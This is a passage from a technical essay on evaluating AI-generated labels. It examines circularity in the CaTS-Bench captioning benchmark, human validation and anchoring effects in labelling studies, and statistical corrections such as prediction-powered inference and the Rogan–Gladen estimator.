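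Among the other fine-tuned models, QwenVL gained 0.071 in BLEU on synthetic references and 0.030 on human-rewritten ones, while LLaVA and Phi-4 gained less than 0.01 on either. Resembling the labeller can raise a fine-tuned model's score only if the model has learned from the labeller's captions.

CaTS-Bench attributes the lower scores on human-rewritten captions to their richer, less formulaic writing. That is plausible, and the near-duplicate counts support it. The paper also concludes that fine-tuning helps mainly because the data is better and more human-like, not because there is more of it. The scores cannot establish this, because they do not compare training sets of different sizes or quality.

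Gemini's BLEU lead over GPT-4o grows from 0.023 on the human-rewritten references to 0.045 on Gemini's own captions, or from 26% to 35% in relative terms. This looks like another sign of circularity, but Gemini's relative lead over Claude 3 Haiku shrinks from 31% to 26%. A simple advantage for Gemini on its own captions would not produce both changes.

The history of the human-rewritten captions may explain it, since GPT-4o wrote some of the drafts and Claude wrote none. The published scores allow a check that the paper does not make. Dividing each system's BLEU score on human-rewritten references by its score on synthetic ones gives these results for models without fine-tuning:

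| Model | Share of BLEU kept on human-rewritten references | Did its family write drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | Yes |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 73% | No |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 72% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 70% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | Yes |
| The other eight systems | 55–63% | No |

Except for LLaVA, models from the families that wrote drafts kept more of their score than the rest, which suggests that the edited captions still carry some of the drafting models' style. This is only a correlation among 14 systems, but the pattern affects rankings. Gemma 3 12B ranks third of all 20 systems on the human-rewritten references and twelfth on Gemini's captions, although scores from third to ninth place on the human-rewritten set are very close.

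Gemini also wrote drafts for the human-rewritten captions, so those captions are not a neutral standard for Gemini or for models trained on its text. These models would probably score even lower against captions people wrote from scratch. The editors changed relatively little of the drafts about COVID-19 and road injuries, which make up a quarter of the human-rewritten set.

#### Rewriting the captions without changing the facts

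To test the effect of wording more cleanly, the team had GPT-4o, Gemma 27B and Llama 90B paraphrase Gemini's captions from four of the sources, with instructions to preserve every fact and number. They then scored six models against each new set. The rankings were similar to the original ones, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. The team concludes that the benchmark measures understanding and does not reward models for imitating Gemini's style.

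That conclusion is too strong for close competitors. Gemini beat GPT-4o by 0.027 in BLEU on Gemini's original captions, but the difference was between −0.003 and +0.003 on the three paraphrased sets. Such a change barely affects a correlation across six models of very different quality.

Claude 3 Haiku also lost ground to GPT-4o on the paraphrases, by about a third to a half as much as Gemini did, so Gemini's lost lead was not entirely due to its having written the original captions. On ROUGE-L, Gemini stayed ahead of GPT-4o, but its lead shrank from 0.028 to between 0.007 and 0.018. The paraphrases support a modest version of the team's claim: weak models score poorly whoever words the references, but the order of two similar models can depend on the wording.

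### Accuracy and overlap can disagree

Fine-tuned Idefics 2 reached a BLEU score of 0.278 against Gemini's captions, while Gemini reached 0.173. Gemini could score lower against its own captions because it wrote them with one prompt, which included the window's statistics, and generated its test answers with another.

Idefics 2 also beats Gemini on BLEU with human-rewritten references, although it makes more numerical errors. The team later tested two newer models on the same references:

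| System | BLEU | Mean correct | Maximum correct | Minimum correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics 2, fine-tuned | 0.131 | 85.9% | 97.2% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.113 | 89.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 92.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.083 | 96.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.058 | 92.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

For these five systems, the order by BLEU is almost the reverse of the order by accuracy, though some of the weaker models do badly on both. CaTS-Bench says that newer models do not consistently outperform older ones, but both newer models beat their predecessors on all three statistics and on numeric fidelity, while scoring lower on word overlap. Under the agreement formula, a student can score lower because it is better than its labeller, and here better models also score lower because of their wording.

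Checking stated statistics against the data avoids this problem but covers little of the caption. CaTS-Bench presents one of Idefics 2's captions, about death rates in Papua New Guinea, as a success because its mean of 6.49 is close to the true 6.52. The same caption also describes the global death rate, in a sentence that the score for stated statistics does not cover. The global rate falls from 7.57 to 7.16 over the period in Idefics 2's caption but rises from 7.53 to 8.57 in Gemini's.

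A language model also has to extract the stated values from each caption before code can check them. CaTS-Bench used Gemini 2.0 Flash for this, the same model that wrote the labels. Repeating the extraction with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku gave similar rankings, particularly for the mean.

The results for standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their mean, have a more serious problem. The team calls the models' near-total failure on some sources "a fundamental capability gap", but the answer key may be responsible for some of these failures. Every system in the detailed breakdown scored zero on farm productivity, including a version of QwenVL that writes and runs code. The sample record for that source contains no standard deviation to compare with.

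The same code-writing system was right 96% of the time on crime data but only 3% of the time on population data, possibly because standard deviation has two common formulas, one dividing by n and the other by n − 1. The sample border-crossing record uses n. For a population series with five values, dividing by n − 1 makes the result about 12% larger (a factor of √(5/4)), which is outside the 5% tolerance. For a crime series of average length, 77 values, the difference is less than 1%. A correct program could therefore fail on short series just because it divided by n − 1.

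### Finding the right hour

*CaTS-Bench* also includes 910 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 460 come from a set from which the team removed every question that the model Qwen 2.5 Omni answered correctly. This could put related models, such as QwenVL, at a disadvantage. Five other models also did worse on the remaining questions, by 5 to 29 percentage points, so the filter does select harder questions. But none of the five was a Qwen model, so the comparison does not rule out an extra disadvantage for Qwen models.

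The other 450 questions test whether a model can match values to times. The model is given a list of hourly readings, the time of the first reading and a later time, and must pick the value at that later time from four options. The options are mostly readings from nearby hours, and random guessing would score 25%. In one example, the list has about 60 temperatures starting at 22:00, and the correct answer is the reading 17 hours later.

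On long series, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 17% and 27%, depending on how far into the series the requested reading was. GPT-5.1 scored between 23% and 35%, while a short program that counts the hours got every question right. With only six readings, Gemini scored 47%, and the ten models ranged from 21% to 57%. Adding a chart to the six numbers lowered Gemini's score to 35%, which is a concern because its labelling prompt also combined numbers with a chart.

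These results may understate how well current models can find a reading. The questions required a one-letter answer, which left no room to count step by step, and the tested models are well behind those of late 2026. A model that can reason at length or run code should do much better, but a labeller that writes a caption directly may have the same difficulty as the tested models.

The prompt for the CaTS-Bench labels gave Gemini the highest value in each window but not when it occurred, and included an instruction to report dates. The manual check did not cover dates, so a caption could give the correct peak at the wrong time and still count as correct. Neither the paper's fact check nor its score for stated statistics would show how often this happened.

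The harbour table is safer because every row includes its hour, so the labeller does not have to count from midnight.

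## How researchers have checked labels and scores against human judgement

The CaTS-Bench team asked people to verify claims, to guess which captions a model had written and to rewrite captions. A good result on one of these tasks is only weak evidence about results on the others. People can answer at least four questions about a model-written text, and each question needs its own set-up.

| Question | What the person needs | What a good result leaves open |
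|---|---|---|
| Is the text true to the record? | The source record | Whether it includes the facts that matter |
| Would an expert have written it? | An expert's text on the same case, or the expertise to do without one | Whether the expert was right |
| Do people prefer it? | Other texts to compare it with | Whether it is accurate |
| Does the automatic score rank systems as people do? | Human scores for several systems | Whether the score can be trusted on a single text |

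On the harbour day, "some rain fell and the wind varied" is true, but no forecaster would write it. A forecaster might write "A cold front brought the afternoon's rain", and many readers would prefer that to a list of figures, but nobody could confirm it from the table.

### Is the text true to the record?

In *FUTURAL*, an EU-funded project for rural areas, Popovici and Dobre (2024) put this question to human evaluators. They wanted to give farmers weather forecasts in plain language. They trained a small Llama 2 model on 44,550 examples from the website Meteoblue, each pairing a day of weather data in three-hour steps with the site's own text bulletin. They picked the coordinates at random from around the world, so software presumably wrote most of these bulletins.

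The evaluators compared about 500 of the model's bulletins with the data. They scored a text 0 if it was inaccurate, 0.5 if it had the right trend but small mistakes, and 1 if it was almost or completely correct. Their mean score was 0.82, and GPT-4's mean on the same scale was 0.81. Popovici and Dobre conclude that GPT-4 aligns well with human judgement and can approximate it in later evaluations.

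Two nearly equal means can't support that conclusion. A mean of 0.82 could come from 82 perfect texts and 18 useless ones, or from 64 perfect texts and 36 with small mistakes. Even raters who use each grade equally often may give the low grades to different texts. Suppose, more simply, that two raters each accept 82 of the same 100 texts and reject 18:

| Which texts they reject | Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
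|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 18 | 82 | 0 | 18 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Unrelated choices | 67 | 30 | 3 | 70% | −0.02 |
| Never the same text | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | −0.22 |

Both raters have a mean of 0.82 in every row. Cohen's kappa tells the rows apart by comparing the raters' agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

p_o is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if each rater rejected texts at random at the same rate as before. For these two raters, p_e is 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.705. In the last row, κ is (0.64 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or about −0.22, which is worse than chance. The two FUTURAL means are compatible with any of the three rows.

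The instructions differed too. People judged how accurate each bulletin was, while GPT-4 judged how "plausible" it was, given the data. A bulletin with a believable but wrong wind speed might be rated plausible by GPT-4 but inaccurate by people.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a study of errors in model-written bibliographies, reports details that FUTURAL leaves out. A person and a model judge sorted the same 521 entries, such as titles and document types, into three categories. They agreed on 419, or 80.4%, with a kappa of 0.67. The paper's full table of one rater's choices against the other's shows that the judge was stricter. It put 44 entries that the person considered partial matches into a harsher category, while the reverse happened once. Replacing the judge's labels with the person's for the sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2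 percentage points.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when most labels are good, because two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by chance. If two checkers each reject five labels out of 100 and have two of these in common, they agree on 94%, but kappa is only 0.37. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes classroom videos for which raters often agreed more than 90% of the time but had low kappas, partly because they marked the same event at slightly different times. Two people timing the start of rain from photographs could easily do the same.

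Raters can also have a high kappa and still be wrong. Thomas and colleagues point out that raters who all define student engagement as raising a hand will agree with one another but miss the quiet students who are paying attention. In the harbour example, two checkers who both think that evening begins at 21:00 will accept "the rain had stopped by evening". Thomas and colleagues recommend using kappa to find where and why raters disagree, rather than as a pass mark.

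### Would an expert have written it?

Comparing a model's text with an expert's also tests the model's choice of facts, though it is easy to measure similarity to the expert's style instead. *WeatherQA* (Ma, Hua and colleagues, 2024), an early example, pairs sets of 20 weather maps with short bulletins in which forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center describe where severe storms may develop in the next few hours.

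Two models wrote such bulletins for 80 cases from 2020: GPT-4o, with three examples in its prompt, and a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on bulletins from earlier years. Four forecasters from the centre graded the bulletins from 0 to 9, with up to three points each for the area, the threat's type and likelihood, and the summary's consistency with the maps.

| | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
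| BLEU | 0.138 | 0.267 |
| METEOR, another overlap score | 0.264 | 0.426 |
| BERTScore | 0.864 | 0.899 |
| Forecasters' grade, out of 9 | 2.29 | 2.21 |
| Rank correlation between BLEU and the grade | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The fine-tuned model's BLEU score was nearly twice GPT-4o's, but forecasters graded its bulletins no higher, and any grade of 3 or below counts as poor under the rubric. The last row shows how closely BLEU's ranking of each model's own bulletins matched the ranking by forecasters' grades, with 1 meaning the same order. BLEU was somewhat useful for this, even though it was misleading about which model was better.

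Ma and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model had mainly learned how forecasters write these bulletins, not how they reason about the weather. That may be a little harsh, because Llama 2 is a much weaker model than GPT-4o, and without a grade for it before fine-tuning, nobody can tell how much its content improved. Still, matching the form of the references clearly inflated its scores, even though people had written every reference. Labels from a single model may be easier to imitate because they are more uniform, but replacing them with human texts does not remove the problem.

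An expert's text is also an imperfect standard. One forecaster praised the fine-tuned model for naming severe wind as a threat when the original bulletin had not specified a threat. A score based only on comparison with the original would not count this addition in the model's favor.

*WeatherSyn* compares the claims in forecast reports rather than their wording. Its references are expert-written reports for 31 US cities, and its student models write theirs from weather maps. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, sorts the statements in each report into 18 categories, such as strong wind, cold front or snow. A student's report scores well if it has the same categories on the same days as the expert's. The categories contain no figures, though, so winds of 13 and 20 m/s could both count as "strong".

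The prompt also lists the topics that the expert covered each day, so the test leaves the student little choice of which facts to cover. With this list, 94% of the student's topics matched the expert's, but only 16% did when the list was left out of both training and testing. The claim score therefore measures what a student writes about a given topic, not whether it would have chosen that topic.

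This method depends on Qwen sorting the claims correctly. Annotators reviewed its output for 1,292 test reports and corrected the mistakes. Qwen's original output had an F1 of 94% against the corrected version. To check the students' reports further, a Llama model extracted the claims again and people resolved the disagreements between the two models. This changed the scores by no more than 0.01, but people did not review errors that both models made in the same way.

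### Which text do people prefer?

*WeatherSyn* also had texts ranked directly. Four language models acted as judges and ranked the reports that 11 systems wrote for 144 test cases. Three meteorology experts then reviewed the rankings and corrected them, with the original forecast reports available for reference. The closest contest was between the team's final model, WeatherSyn-DPO, and Gemini 3 Pro:

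| | WeatherSyn-DPO | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1, which counts single words | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| F1 for claims | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Ranked first for factual consistency by model judges | 33% | 24% |
| The same, after the experts' corrections | 29% | 29% |
| Ranked first for summary quality by model judges | 32% | 27% |
| The same, after the experts' corrections | 30% | 31% |

The experts' corrections removed a lead of nine points in factual consistency. The paper states that WeatherSyn "consistently outperforms all baseline methods across all evaluation metrics", but its own results contradict this. Favouritism towards their own model family does not seem to explain why the judges differed from the experts, since one judge was a Gemini model and the panel of judges still ranked Gemini 3 Pro first less often than the experts did.

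Because the experts started from the judges' rankings, they may have agreed with the judges more than they would have if they had ranked the reports from scratch. The true disagreement could therefore be larger than the table shows.

Preference results also depend on who is asked. In the Aberdeen study, a comparison with the professional forecasters' wording would have penalised the word choices that the users liked.

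### Does the automatic score rank systems as people do?

Liu's study of weather captions addresses this question most directly. Its data are much like the harbour table, with one to seven days of hourly temperature, pressure, humidity, wind and rain. Eight captioning methods each ran on three language models. GPT-4o, which received the data, graded the captions out of ten for statistical accuracy, physical coherence, meteorological relevance and overall quality. Five meteorologists, three with doctorates in atmospheric science and two who were senior forecasters at national centres, graded them on the same four criteria.

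The experts agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.94. The experts and GPT-4o ranked the eight methods in the same order for overall quality, except for two that GPT-4o tied. Liu's own method, WeatherTGD, came first in both rankings.

A correlation of 0.94 looks better than the experts' agreement with one another, but the two figures are not directly comparable. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports a similar pattern and explains it by averaging. The judge's scores go up against the mean of several people, in which individual quirks partly cancel out, while the figure for people compares them one by one. If any two raters have a correlation of ρ, one more rater of the same quality would have a correlation with the average of k raters of

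r = ρ √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

With five raters, and with alpha as a rough estimate of the correlation (ρ = 0.78), r is 0.86, so GPT-4o would still have predicted the panel's average better than a sixth expert. Pooling captions from different methods may explain part of that, because the methods' overall grades from the experts ranged from 5.4 to 8.3, and any competent judge can distinguish captions that differ that much in quality.

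The published averages are also strangely regular. Experts and GPT-4o each have 96 averages, one for every combination of method, language model and criterion, and the experts' average is always between 0.12 and 0.18 lower than GPT-4o's. The test set had 100 weather series. If the gap between the experts' score and GPT-4o's varied by only a third of a point from caption to caption, chance alone should spread the 96 average gaps over a range of roughly 0.15, but the published gaps span only 0.06. Another group should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it to replace experts with a language model judge.

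BLEU also did well in Liu's study, ranking the eight methods as the experts did, except for two whose expert grades differed by 0.01. In *WeatherQA*, by contrast, one model scored much higher than its rival on BLEU, although the forecasters graded it no higher. In *WeatherSyn*, the team's first fine-tuned model scored 0.43 on BLEU-1 against Gemini 3 Pro's 0.37, but in their final rankings the experts put it first for factual consistency in only 11% of cases, against 29% for Gemini.

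Training probably explains the difference. None of Liu's methods involved training on the reference captions, so none had an advantage in matching their style. In the other two studies, the models with inflated scores had been trained on texts like the references. Three studies are not many, but they suggest that overlap scores are much safer for comparing systems that have had equal exposure to the references.

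When overlap metrics and a model judge rank systems differently, it can be impossible to tell which ranking is right without human scores. *SynopticBench*, which also uses human-written forecast discussions as references, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro last among 12 entries on BERTScore and ROUGE-L. Its model judge ranks the same system first, with a score of 0.42 against 0.28 for the next best. Style clearly affects the overlap scores, because the entry with the highest METEOR score just reuses a random old discussion from the same place and month. But the judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same model family as the winner, which may bias its scores. Forecasters' ratings of even a small sample would help to show which ranking is right.

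### How a draft influences the person who checks it

Several of these checks started from a model's output, which risks anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a value they have just seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this tendency in 1974. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) recounts their experiment, in which people's estimates differed by 20 percentage points depending on whether they were first given a high or a low number, though the number was irrelevant to the question. Unlike that number, a draft label is usually at least partly right, so people have good reason to trust it and are less likely to notice its errors.

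Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how GPT-4's suggestions affected labelling by 410 annotators. They marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community support. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, while others worked unaided. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

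| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the group's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 when the group's labels are the ground truth | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the human labels changed. The F1 of 0.79 is for suggestions shown as plain text. The overlap was above 80% even when annotators saw a notice that the suggestions came from AI. Suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Unaided annotators found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while those with suggestions found it in 19.

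People given suggestions felt more confident but took longer, perhaps partly because they had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. The themes were open to interpretation, and unaided annotators often disagreed, so this experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. Schroeder and colleagues also note that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than experts.

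An older experiment with trained annotators did test quality. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For 360 sentences, they made three sets of reference answers. A person wrote one set from scratch and another person reviewed it. For the other two sets, people corrected the output of a parser, either Turbo or RBG, without knowing where the draft came from. These are the percentages of words for which each parser matched the reference, counting both the word's grammatical link and the type of link:

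| Reference answers | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers tied when scored against human-written answers, but each scored more than three points higher than the other when the answers came from its own corrected output. Both also scored higher against the other parser's corrected output than against the human-written answers, because the parsers shared some tendencies.

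For each sentence, someone who had not worked on it then ranked the conflicting answers without knowing their sources. These judges preferred the human-written answer in 58–64% of disagreements about grammatical links. That share rose to 78–81% when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser proposed, and fell to 52–58% when both parsers had proposed the same answer. So anchoring lowered the quality of the reference answers, mostly by letting through errors that only one parser made.

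Anchoring can be a danger even with numbers that a checker can look up. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people missed errors when they checked AI readings of emissions tables. They missed more when they had to supply the right value than when they only had to mark the reading as wrong, which suggests that some avoided the extra work. They also made fewer unnecessary corrections when they had to supply the value. People with a favourable view of AI tended to miss more errors, and those with a negative view tended to "correct" more readings that were already right.

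These results are a reason for caution about the 94% in *WeatherSyn* and the approval rate for EarthAlign's captions. Both figures measure how often people left a draft unchanged, which at best approximates how often it was right. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong, and the checkers catch 60 of the errors. The corrected set still contains the other 40, so the model scores 94% against it, though its true accuracy is 90%. A perfect model would score only 96%.

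Anchored labels can favour one judge over another as well. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of language models' political biases, reused labels from annotators who had seen an earlier judge's assessment. The paper warns that agreement with these labels is too high for any judge that resembles the earlier one. It therefore reports separately on the labels that the annotators had changed. On those, the model GLM-4.7 agreed with people slightly more than Claude did, with weighted kappas of 0.38 and 0.33. (Weighted kappa counts a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement.)

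### Checking, rewriting and writing blind

Researchers who want human labels for the harbour days can ask people to check the labeller's draft, rewrite it, or write their own labels from the source record alone.

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Removing clear errors, such as wrong units | Errors that people miss become ground truth |
| Rewriting | Making the wording more natural and varied | The draft's facts and phrases may survive |
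| Writing blind | Finding out what people would have written | It takes effort, and writers differ |

Checking seems the method most likely to save time, although the experiment with GPT-4's suggestions found no saving. That task involved ticking themes, whereas writing a weather summary from 24 rows of data surely takes longer than reading a finished one, so checking should still save time for weather labels. However, it is a poor way to find omissions, because a checker who reads about the afternoon's wind and rain has little reason to think of the low temperature at dawn.

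Rewriting requires more thought and can remove much of the labeller's style. But the human-rewritten captions in CaTS-Bench suggest that traces of the drafts can remain.

People who write blind, without seeing the labeller's output, can't copy its mistakes, but they still make their own. In a second experiment, Berzak and colleagues had two people annotate the same 300 sentences from scratch, and the two agreed on 88.3% of grammatical links and their types. A different reviewer then corrected each version without seeing the other, and agreement rose to 90.3%. Writers of open-ended summaries will differ much more, as the Aberdeen forecasters' uses of "by evening" show. A single blind summary is therefore a weak standard for content, and several are better.

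When two annotators correct the same draft, they may agree because both left it unchanged, so higher agreement does not by itself mean better labels. Berzak and colleagues cite an early project in which agreement on parts of speech was 92.8% when annotators worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output.

Researchers can combine the methods if the blind work comes first. Annotators for *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations, first labelled each item without seeing the model judge's answer. Where they disagreed with the judge, they read its label and reasons and decided whether its answer was acceptable. The paper does not count these later decisions as independent agreement. For the harbour days, people could write down the main facts from the table before opening the labeller's summary. They would then notice the missing low at dawn, and could still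 accept reasonable wording they would not have chosen themselves.

Berzak and colleagues suggest a compromise that takes less work, in which people check the answers that several parsers agree on and annotate the rest from scratch. This method suits weather labels less well, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Teams that only have the resources to check labels can measure how many errors their checkers miss by planting known errors in some of the labels. If the checkers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%. If they also find 60 real errors, the labels probably contained about 100. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If all the planted errors were wrong units, which are easy to spot, the
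catch rate would be too high.

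## Correcting a score with a small human-labelled sample

Fixing every bad label takes a lot of work and is sometimes unnecessary. If researchers only want one number, such as a student model's average score, they can leave the model-written labels alone and have people label a random sample of the items. They can then use the sample to estimate how much the model-written labels raise or lower the score, and correct for it.

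In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this idea into a general method, usually called PPI. Survey statisticians already had the same formula for averages, called the "difference estimator".

### The correction, step by step

Suppose a test asks one true-or-false question about each of 5,200 harbour days, such as whether the afternoon was windy. The student answers from photographs, and the labeller writes the answer key from the table. Researchers draw 200 days at random, and forecasters write their own key for those days without seeing the labeller's. On the other 5,000 days, the student scores 0.84 with the labeller's key. On the 200 days with both keys, it scores 0.83 with the labeller's and 0.76 with the forecasters'. The corrected score is

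(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i) = 0.84 + (0.76 − 0.83) = 0.77.

Here f is 1 if the student's answer matches the labeller's key and 0 if not, and y is 1 if it matches the forecasters' key and 0 if not. The first sum covers the N = 5,000 days with only model labels, and the second covers the n = 200 days with both model and forecaster labels.

The precision of the result depends on how often the two keys disagree. These are possible counts for the 200 days:

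| | Right by the human key | Wrong by the human key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by the model key | 142 | 24 | 166 |
| Wrong by the model key | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The keys disagree on 24 + 10 = 34 days, or 17%. The difference f − y is 1 on 24 days, −1 on ten and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.17 − 0.07² = 0.165. The variance of f is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

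√(0.165/200 + 0.134/5,000) = 0.029.

The 200 human labels alone would give a score of 0.76 with a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24/200) = 0.030. The 5,000 model labels therefore add about as much precision as 14 more human labels would. If the keys disagreed on 38 days instead of 34, with the same average difference, the corrected score would be less precise than the score from the human labels alone.

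More model labels would hardly help. Increasing them from 5,000 to five million would reduce the standard error from 0.0292 to 0.0287, because almost all of it comes from the 200 days with human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about a related correction. The correction is useful here mainly as a warning about the uncorrected score of 0.84, which lies outside the corrected score's 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.83.

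### What the method assumes

PPI makes no assumption about the quality of the labels, but it requires the human sample and the remaining items to come from the same population, which random sampling ensures. Suppose the labeller's key raises the score by 3 points on calm days and by 23 points on stormy ones, and one day in five is stormy. The average increase is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 23 = 7 points. If the forecasters label only calm days because those are quicker, the correction is 3 points and the corrected score is 0.81 instead of 0.77. Researchers can include extra stormy days if they know each day's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

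Researchers must also finalise the labeller before they use the human sample. If they adjust its prompt until it works well on the 200 days, the labeller will make fewer mistakes on those days than on others, and the correction will be too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method for teams that have to train a labelling model on their only human sample.

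The standard error formula assumes that the items are independent, but neighbouring days at one station are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments. Researchers could resample whole weeks of the harbour data.

Each student needs its own correction. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, correction would lower the score of the labeller's copy by about 10 points and raise its more accurate rival's by about nine, ranking them correctly. The forecasters' key works for both students, because code can score any student against it. If people had graded each student's text instead, every new student would need new grades.

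### The tuned version and the number of labels needed

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that determines how much the model labels count:

0.76 + λ(0.84 − 0.83).

With λ = 1 this is the original correction, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best weight is

λ = cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · var(f)).

On the 200 days, the covariance is 142/200 − 0.83 × 0.76 = 0.079 and the variance of f is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141, so λ is about 0.54. The tuned score is 0.765, with a standard error of 0.026. This is as precise as a score from about 261 human labels alone, compared with 214 for the untuned version.

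*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee in *PPI++*, that its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone, holds only for large samples. The weight is estimated from the human sample, and a small sample may estimate it poorly. For normally distributed scores, tuning the weight helps only if the correlation between human and model scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 human labels and 0.07 for 200. The correlation in the harbour example is 0.49, so tuning should be safe there. *No Free Lunch* also finds that the usual intervals tend to be too narrow when the same labels are used to set the weight and estimate the score. The remedy is to split the human sample in two, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the results.

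These are the approximate numbers of human labels needed for a 95% interval of a given width, if the keys disagree as in the example:

| Width of the interval | Human labels alone | With 5,000 model labels and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ± 6 points | 195 | 150 |
| ± 3 points | 780 | 610 |
| ± 2 points | 1,750 | 1,420 |

Comparing two students takes more human labels than many teams collect. The copy's true accuracy is 90% and its rival's is 95%. With 200 human labels, the measured gap between them has a standard error of 2.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting the gap would take about 430 labels.

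### Why the saving is often at most half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels model labels can replace. The proof covers scores of 0 or 1, random samples, and any correction that is right on average. If ρ is the correlation between the true score and the score by model labels, n human labels combined with any number of model labels give an estimate at most as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) human labels would give alone. In the harbour example, ρ² is 0.24, so adding model labels to 200 human labels gives at most the precision of about 264 human labels.

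Their main result applies when the student is at least as good as the judge. If the model-based scores match the true ones on at least half of the items, but no more often than the student is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. In a true-or-false test, the share of matches equals the judge's accuracy.

Suppose a student model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 claims, and the labeller is wrong about a different 100. The labeller's key marks 200 of the student's answers as wrong, but half of those are right. Researchers know that the other 800 are right, while each of the 200 has an even chance of being right. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without model labels, so each human label is worth 1.8 human labels used alone. As both error rates shrink together, this factor approaches 2. This is the best case, because the two models share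 no errors. If the student is a copy of the labeller, the key marks every answer as right and adds no information.

The harbour labeller has an easier task than the student because it is given the table. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task itself. However, the same labels save less human work as the student improves. If a labeller is right on 98% of claims and its errors are unrelated to the student's, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most about 11 when the student is right 70% of the time, and about 1.5 when the student is right 99% of the time.

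In experiments with a multiple-choice exam and a chatbot test, the limit exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor stayed below 2 when the tested model was stronger than the judge. Dorner and colleagues also prove that high agreement does not guarantee any saving in human labels. If the tested model is usually right, a judge that approves nearly everything agrees with people most of the time, but its verdicts hardly help to find the model's mistakes.

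### Correcting with the judge's error rates

Another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. It uses two rates from the human sample: sensitivity (q₁), the share of right answers that the model marks as right, and specificity (q₀), the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. If p is the share of all answers that the model marks as right, the corrected score, in the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is

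(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the harbour example, q₁ is 142/152 = 0.934 and q₀ is 24/48 = 0.5, so the corrected score is 0.34/0.434 = 0.78. Its standard error is about 0.053, nearly twice that of the score from the human labels alone. The error is this large because the labeller's key marks only half of the student's mistakes as wrong, which makes the denominator small and magnifies the uncertainty in the estimates.

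The advantage of this method is that researchers can sometimes reuse the error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a PPI++ correction applies to only one tested model, while Rogan–Gladen rates can be used for several if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on all of them. That assumption is risky when some of the tested models were trained on the judge's labels, because the judge will probably miss the errors they share with it.

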